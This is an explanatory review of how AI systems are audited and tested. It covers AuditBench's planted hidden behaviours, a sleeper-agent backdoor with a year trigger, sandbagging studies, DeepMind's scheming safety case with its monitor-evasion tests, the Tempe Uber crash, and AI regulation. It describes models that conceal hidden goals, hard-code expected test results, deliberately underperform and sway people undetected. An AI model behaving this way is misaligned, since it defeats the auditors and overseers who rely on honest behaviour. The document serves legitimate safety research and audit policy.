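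A low VC dimension is therefore not enough to make a system certifiable from outside. The straight-line classifiers are certifiable because a tester can query a few known points to determine whether any permitted change alters the label. Ashtiani and colleagues call these points a witness set. A tester of the road system would need a similar set of images around each photograph, and nobody knows how to find one for an ordinary vision network.

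The exceptional point is much easier to catch if the tester can wait until it appears. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this as a game. An attacker alters a classifier to change its answer on one randomly drawn input, the trigger, while changing its answers on at most a small share ε of all inputs. A defender receives either the original classifier with a random input or the altered one with the trigger, and must say which.

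The defender can query the classifier on random inputs, use the answers to predict its label for the new input, and raise an alarm if the prediction is wrong. A classifier with a single exceptional point will almost certainly give the same label to every random input, so a different label on the new input triggers the alarm. With unlimited computing time, a version of this strategy works reliably whenever ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender needs only queries and knowledge of the class the classifier belongs to.

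A defender with realistic computing time can still succeed for some classes, such as small decision trees when all inputs are equally likely. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can succeed for every circuit of moderate size, even with full access to its internals. Neural networks can simulate such circuits, so no efficient defender can succeed for every network either, though the networks that ordinary training produces may be easier to defend.

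## Comparing behavioural tests with internal inspection

The proofs concern faults that someone has hidden as well as possible. Experiments can show whether looking inside a system helps investigators find faults that are less well hidden. Researchers plant a known fault, give investigators different tools, and count how often they find the fault with each tool.

### Fifty-six models with planted faults

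*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 language models, each a copy of the publicly downloadable Llama 3.3 70B trained to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, while treating everyone else normally. Another is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. A third is "solving" impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code.

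The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour in the assistant. Many of these models described their hidden behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers also trained them to conceal it. One method used mainly examples of replies that did not reveal the behaviour. The other, which worked better, added confessions as examples of what not to say. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

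The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models. It could always talk to the target and set the target's instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right. Each configuration had 16 runs on each target model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

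Seven of the extra tools were behavioural. The investigator could write the first words of the target's reply, have the target write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text outside the chat format. Each of these three tools had a second version, in which another model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and returned all the replies. The seventh tool was a set of 50 test conversations from Petri, an automated tester.

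The other five tools used the target's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder breaks that activity down into features, each described in words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activity. The logit lens shows which words score highest partway through the network's computation. Two steering tools add a fixed pattern to the activity, one to make replies more honest and the other to encourage confessions.

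| Extra tool | Runs in which the investigator identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the three ways of prompting, with the investigator writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Plain text, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User messages, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Openings of replies, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
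| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all behavioural. They gave the investigator no new kind of access, because it could already prompt in the same three ways, but it had failed to benefit from them when it had to write the prompts itself.

The internal tools helped with only one of the four groups of models.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | What the concealment training used | Average effect of the five internal tools |
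|---|---|---|
| Documents | Concealing replies | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Documents | Concealing replies and confessions | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Concealing replies | Less than 1 point |
| Conversations | Concealing replies and confessions | −3.8 points |

The best behavioural tool, which had models continue plain text from prompts written by a second model, was also uneven. It succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of runs on the two groups trained on documents, but its overall average of 58.0 per cent implies only about 31 per cent on the models trained on conversations. A model that learned a behaviour from documents may reveal it when asked to write more text of that kind, so this tool may do worse on faults that arise in other ways. In the hardest group, no tool of either kind beat conversation alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

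An internal tool could still make a large difference in a particular case. In the easier group of document-trained models, the investigator identified scepticism towards laws that regulate AI in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle, but 15 with each of two behavioural tools. No internal tool helped it identify favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. But when the target wrote user messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This prompted the investigator to compare how the target treated people from different companies, and it identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

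### Evidence that goes unused

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence by showing it to a model that had access to the right answer. Some tools that produced good evidence did little to help the investigator, a difference they call the tool-to-agent gap.

The investigator often barely used the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, it never used that option. When it could write the start of a reply, it often used words that the target would probably have produced anyway. Having a second model write many prompts avoided both problems.

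A tool could also mislead the investigator. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on those. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often as without them. Petri still helped with some behaviours. The investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 without, but a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 with Petri and 60 without.

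The investigator sometimes missed the right explanation even when it had good evidence. For the model that cheated on programming problems, the sparse autoencoder returned features about the format of test inputs and outputs, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code. It made a similar mistake with behavioural evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the investigator called this flattery.

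Recognising evidence for a known fault is easier than working out what the fault is. Kauffmann and colleagues' task was easier because anyone could see that the highlighted patches of their X-rays contained writing. A list of features from a language model takes more interpretation, and a more capable investigator might have made better use of it.

### What AuditBench does and doesn't compare

AuditBench compares individual tools rather than levels of access. An auditor with full access could combine the activation oracle with the best behavioural tools, but the investigator had only one extra tool at a time. The researchers also tuned their tools on 12 of the models, all of which had the easier kind of concealment training. This may partly explain why the internal tools did badly on models with the harder kind.

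The success rates are less precise than they would be with 896 independent runs. The 16 runs on each model all concern the same fault, so there are effectively at most 56 independent cases, and a difference of a few percentage points means little. Every model had a planted fault, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the investigator would report a fault in a sound model. A run counted as a success if any of ten guesses was right, which is generous because a developer would have to check all ten.

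Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because the training used to plant them changes a small and fairly readable part of a network's activity. That should have favoured the internal tools, but the behavioural tools still did better. It is harder to predict which would do better on a fault that arose gradually during ordinary training.

The best tools are behavioural because they use only inputs and outputs, but they need more access than a public chat window provides. A tester must be able to write part of the model's reply, make the model write as the user, or bypass the chat format. Companies can withhold all three kinds of access, which would leave an outside tester closer to the 35.5 per cent that the investigator achieved with conversation alone.

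None of the 14 behaviours involved a newly formed category. Each could be described in one English sentence, and the judge compared the investigator's guesses with that sentence. A road system that confuses moose with lorries in fog can't answer questions about itself, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on such a system with these tools.

The first version of AuditBench also contained an unintended fault. After finishing a reply, some models went on to invent the user's answer. The researchers found this in about a fifth of the roughly 11,000 transcripts they searched from earlier investigations. To explain it, they needed the training data, where about 11 per cent of the examples for one kind of concealment training had a user's message in place of the model's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

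### Other planted faults

Sheshadri and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which teams of people looked for planted faults. In the first (Marks and colleagues, 2025), three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. In the second (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests.

The second result fits Mahran's theory, in which a failed test proves nothing about a system that may not be cooperating. It also shows that the ranking of tools in AuditBench may not hold for faults outside its 14 behaviours, none of which was sandbagging.

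*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, describes a case where inspection did very well. Researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training didn't remove the behaviour. But a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity detected whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50.

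A tester who used only prompts from 2023 would have seen nothing wrong. The classifier would also have found nothing in those prompts, because it detects the trigger only in inputs that contain it. The classifier is therefore better suited to monitoring a system in use than to finding an unknown trigger beforehand.

### How much access auditors need

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than queries to scrutinise an AI system closely. They can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. They also can't test parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks harmful replies, for instance, they can't tell how the model would behave without it. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the system's answers to them without repairing the underlying fault.

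Auditors with access to a model's weights can search for failures by calculating the gradient instead of estimating it. Djilani and colleagues found that attacks using a defended network's internals succeeded on far more images than attacks using only its responses. Access to the weights also lets auditors retrain a model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see what they call outside-the-box information, such as training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. The unplanned fault in AuditBench shows why this information can matter. They suggest protecting trade secrets by letting auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights.

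Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an audit needs at least black-box access, meaning the ability to query the finished system. The same training data, training procedure or network design can produce systems that behave differently, so auditors must query a particular system to see how it behaves. Black-box access also reveals few trade secrets, lets auditors try situations that haven't yet arisen, and allows them to use the same tests after a developer changes the network's design. Cen and Alur compare it to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to inspect every component as well.

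Cen and Alur say the results of such an audit are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. This claim is too strong if the system can recognise a test or the company gives the auditor a different version from the one it releases. Cen and Alur list manipulation of audits as a problem for future work.

They also show that the amount of access a company offers may depend on whether the company or the auditor has the burden of proof. Suppose a driving system may fail to brake for at most 1 per cent of animals, and it passes 100 independent trials without a failure. At 95 per cent confidence, its failure rate could still be almost 3 per cent. If the law presumes that the system complies, it passes, because the auditor has no evidence against it. If the law presumes that it doesn't comply, the company needs about 300 trials without a failure to prove that it does.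 The company has a reason to let the auditor run more trials only under the second rule.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access isn't always sufficient, and add that it can't reveal a developer's intentions or show whether the developer followed good practice. But they think auditors often don't need access to the whole development process, whereas Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit requires greater scrutiny.

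AuditBench partly supports each side. Its best results came from queries alone, but even the best tool missed the planted behaviour in 42 per cent of runs. The results also varied so much with the kind of query and who wrote the prompts that "black-box audit" is too vague a description. Casper and colleagues are therefore right to demand that auditors state their access and methods, even for purely behavioural audits.

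### What inspection cannot yet guarantee

Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present, but that verifying its absence requires internal analysis. Current methods of internal analysis, however, explain only a fraction of what a network does. A team that examines 30 per cent of a network's computations and finds no mechanism for deception, for example, could have missed one in the other 70 per cent. The team might also check the 1,000 features that look most suspicious and miss a feature involved in deception because its description seems harmless. Like a behavioural search that finds no failures, such an inspection supports a claim only about what the team examined.

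Many internal tools rely on a simpler substitute for the network, such as a sparse autoencoder trained to reproduce its activity. The substitute may produce the same activity in a different way, so a mechanism in one may be missing from the other.

Even careful studies of small networks have needed correction. In 2023, one team explained how such networks learn group operations, which are rules for combining things such as rotations. Another team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

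Inspection tools can also fail when inputs change, often without any sign. Barez and colleagues report that steering patterns derived from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks, and that features can become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. A classifier that detects "moose" in the road system's internal activity by day might therefore miss it at dusk. To rely on the classifier, engineers would have to test it on labelled images from both conditions, so inspection would still depend on a form of behavioural testing.

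Internal inspection is also harder when a system forms new categories. The public sparse autoencoder used for AuditBench was made for the original Llama model and may have had no features for what the later training added. Similarly, an autoencoder made before the road system encountered moose may have no feature for its moose category. Engineers could train a new autoencoder, but they would still have to find out which images activate each feature before they could describe it. Barez and colleagues add that networks may represent some concepts that people have no words for.

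An inspection, like a test, describes the system at one moment. Barez and colleagues warn that when a system keeps learning, the mechanism behind a behaviour may change while the measured behaviour stays the same. If the road system began to recognise moose by the snow around them, its winter test scores might not change. Engineers who repeated the inspection might notice the new mechanism before summer, but only if they examined the part of the network that had changed.

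## Using behavioural evidence in safety decisions

Tests and inspections leave gaps, but a company still has to decide whether to release a system, and a regulator may have to decide whether to allow it. In many industries they rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. The argument matters because a test result supports a decision only if the test measures the right thing and resembles real use closely enough.

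### A case built on behavioural tests

In 2025 Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. The argument had two steps:

1. To cause severe harm while working inside the company, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
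2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

If both steps hold, the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals are. The evidence for the second step came from behavioural tests. Five measured stealth, for example by having the model cover its tracks or phrase forbidden content so that a monitoring program would miss it. Eleven measured situational awareness, mostly with tasks the model could complete only by noticing and changing a setting in a configuration file. DeepMind took the model's weak results as evidence that it lacked these abilities.

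*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people who spent about a day a week on it for three months. To counter a developer's tendency to confirm its own conclusions, the reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They praised DeepMind for its clear argument and for publishing its tests, but concluded that the results only weakly supported the case's main claim.

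One objection was that nine of the eleven awareness tests checked the same ability, the one involving configuration files, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. The lower count can greatly weaken the evidence that a model lacks awareness. Suppose a model without awareness fails any one test 95 per cent of the time, and a model with awareness fails it 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because it gives up early or uses tools badly. Each independent failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks awareness by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. Starting from even odds, eleven such failures would raise the probability that it lacks awareness to over 99 per cent, but three would raise it only to 80 per cent.

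Barrett and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in words rather than numbers, which they thought would be too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that the model doesn't reliably show the behaviour these tests measure, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the awareness that would matter in use. Most of the tests lasted a single session, whereas a model with a memory could build up awareness over many. Tests of a frozen copy have the same weakness when the original keeps forming categories.

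The evidence from the stealth tests was little better. The reviewers thought only two of the five meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. In another, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without being detected, which the reviewers counted as weak evidence against the claim.

They also challenged the first step of the argument. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out unintended orders for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. These accidents show that ordinary oversight can let a very harmful change through even when nobody is trying to hide it, though they don't show that a scheming model would find sabotage easy.

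The most general objection was that behavioural tests alone could never justify such a high-stakes decision. Where a failure could cause severe harm, engineers typically have to show that its probability is around one in a billion, and Littlewood and Strigini argued that testing can't show this. A regulator might accept a higher failure rate for a model that people supervise closely, but DeepMind set no target, so nobody could say how much evidence would have been enough.

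DeepMind had the chance to comment on a draft of the review, but the published version includes no reply. DeepMind had already acknowledged in its paper that the model might have done badly on purpose, that the tests might be too specific, and that the human comparison groups were small, but it still expected the case to hold for the near future. The reviewers judged the case as a justification for deployment, although they couldn't establish that DeepMind had used it as one. Their criticisms matter less if the case was only research.

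### How unstable categories contributed to a death

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation of the crash as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

The car's software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other", and used the category to predict where each would go. It generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow the lane, and it treated "other" objects as stationary. It also used an object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the object's category changed.

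| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
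| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the road throughout, but the software kept losing the record of her movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her as if she were a stationary object. With 1.2 seconds left, it was too late to steer. The software then delayed its response for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to prevent violent reactions to false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

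Any part of a system that relies on categories can fail in this way when the categories change. Engineers had chosen the categories in this case, but a system that forms its own may change them for reasons that nobody anticipated.

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Even if none of those runs had failed, the record would only have put an upper limit of about 0.006 per cent on the failure rate per run. It would have been little evidence of how the cars would respond to a person wheeling a bicycle across the road at night, because few runs would have included one. A track test of that situation would have been far more informative, and it was feasible. After the crash, Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom ran one with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo of the same model, using its factory-fitted emergency braking, either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly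 before hitting it.

A tester could have looked for the underlying fault with a metamorphic test. In a simulator, the tester moves an object across the road at a constant speed and varies only its appearance, for example by hanging bags on the bicycle. The car should brake at about the same point each time. If it brakes much later when the object is harder to classify, something in the system depends too heavily on the category.

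Such tests can show that a car brakes too late, but not why. The Tempe car slowed slightly in the last few seconds before the crash, which an observer could have mistaken for a response to the woman. The recorded data showed that it was slowing for a planned right turn. Uber gave the NTSB these data and a playback of what the sensors had detected, and the investigators used them to reconstruct each change in how the software classified the woman and predicted her path. The logs already contained the categories and predictions that one part of the software passed to the next, so the investigators didn't have to interpret any network's weights.

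### Making up for what tests leave open

Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when its category changed. In the company's simulation, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash. Developers need other measures for faults that, unlike this one, have not been found.

Developers can restrict the system to conditions like those in which they tested it, which reduces the risk from distribution shift. Uber's software drove the car only on mapped routes, and company rules excluded heavy rain, snow and speeds above 45 miles per hour. But the crash happened within these limits. Uber had set none for darkness, and a limit on where the car drives can't control who or what walks into the road. When Uber resumed testing, it kept to a one-mile loop and 25 miles per hour or less. The lower speed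 helps even with hazards nobody has listed, because the car needs less distance to stop.

A second restriction applies to what a newly formed category may cause the system to do. A developer could allow it to make the car more cautious but never less. The car would run a frozen, tested version alongside the learning one and apply whichever version's braking was harder:

braking(x) = max(braking_tested(x), braking_learning(x)).

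The car then still brakes for every image x that makes the tested version brake. So if conditions don't change, it can't miss braking more often than the tested version would, however the categories shift. Part of the evidence from the last test still holds while the system keeps learning before the next one. By contrast, the Tempe software usually ignored an object it couldn't identify unless the object was directly in the car's path.

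The rule can still fail by making the car brake needlessly, which is also dangerous because following drivers may not stop in time. Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, though the NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed needless braking. The rule also leaves in place any failure to brake that the tested version already had.

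Monitoring in use can reveal failures too rare to appear in a test, and gradual changes in what the cameras record. It works only if someone examines the records and acts on them. Uber had a camera pointing at the operator who was supposed to supervise the Tempe car, but it rarely checked such recordings. She spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. Monitoring also misses some failures. If a car passes close to a moose without detecting it, its log may contain no sign of a near miss.

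A fallback, such as slowing down for an object the system can't identify, limits the harm from unfamiliar inputs, but something has to trigger it. The Tempe software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then left the response to the operator, but didn't alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact. It would not brake hard if braking could only make the crash less severe and not prevent it.

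Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overestimates how well the system would have performed. Still, a separate braking system could have helped because it didn't depend on the categories in Uber's software.

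Finally, developers can test again when the categories change, since the old results apply only to the old version. Barrett and colleagues say that a safety case should specify in advance what would trigger a new assessment, such as an update, a jump in ability or a new use. DeepMind's case was meant to cover immediate successors for four months, but it had no measurable condition for ending that period sooner.

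For the road system, the trigger could be the share of fresh images on which the new version brakes differently from the old one. If each nightly update changes the response to 0.05 per cent of images, no single update looks alarming, but after a year the responses could differ on as many as 18 per cent. A developer should therefore compare each version with the last one that passed a full test, rather than with the previous night's. Even then, the comparison can miss changes that affect only conditions absent from the sample.

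### Rules for road vehicles

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, an automated car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer must support this with a safety case that includes simulation, track tests and real-road driving. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft rules by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft set no single performance threshold. A UN session record on GlobalAutoRegs describes rules that rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in use.

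This approach suits a system whose failures nobody can list in advance, but it gives whoever judges the safety case a lot of discretion. A manufacturer could produce a long document built on tests as repetitive as DeepMind's. Two of the requirements make such repetitive testing harder to hide. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting how their cars perform after release, and cars must record safety-relevant data for oversight. Investigators of a crash like the one in Tempe would then have a right to expect such records.

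One form of the rules is binding in places that approve vehicles before sale, such as the European Union and Japan. The other is a common standard that countries including the United States, Canada and China can choose whether to adopt. Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM gives about a month after adoption, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027.

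Mondaq also lists a "prohibition on self-modifying AI" among the main requirements. A car that regrouped animals every night on its own would presumably violate it. The manufacturer might still collect images from its cars, train a new version, freeze and test it, and release it as an update. The behavioural evidence would then be much easier to interpret, but no car could use what the fleet had learned about moose until the update was released.

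### Rules for systems that keep learning

Other laws allow learning after release but try to control it. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust throughout their lifecycle. If a system continues to learn in use, its developer must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. This could happen if a road system mislabelled a moose and then learned from that label. The article sets no numerical limit and prescribes no test. It doesn't bind carmakers directly, because the Act leaves the requirements for cars to EU vehicle law. An amendment in force from July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

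The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices apply for approval of changes in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how the maker will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of a program that reads chest X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release each version only if it reaches a stated accuracy.

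A plan works for changes that the maker can describe beforehand. A newly discovered category is harder to plan for, because nobody knows what it will contain or which labelled images would test it. The maker could specify the discovery procedure and limit how the system may use any new category, but the maker would still need a test that applies to categories nobody has seen.

### What outside evaluators can examine

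The DeepMind reviewers worked mainly from published documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim to them at the start, but they had no model of the complete system, including its tools, memory and human supervisors. Barrett and colleagues recommend that trusted reviewers be able to run the tests themselves, change the prompts and conditions, read logs, and watch the monitoring and control mechanisms at work. If a company can't allow this, they ask it to provide at least detailed descriptions of the system, sample logs, and examples of failures and near misses.

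Most of these requests go beyond query access but don't require the model's weights, which some researchers want auditors to have. They would have exposed the Tempe fault if reviewers had checked how predictions changed with the category. They would be less useful against a hidden trigger that never appeared in the logs.

Outside evaluators' access still depends largely on what each developer offers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Barrett and colleagues describe their contact with DeepMind as more limited. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to match it. Both commitments are voluntary, and their value for judging robustness will depend on whether the evaluators can read logs, run their own tests and publish findings the companies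 dislike.
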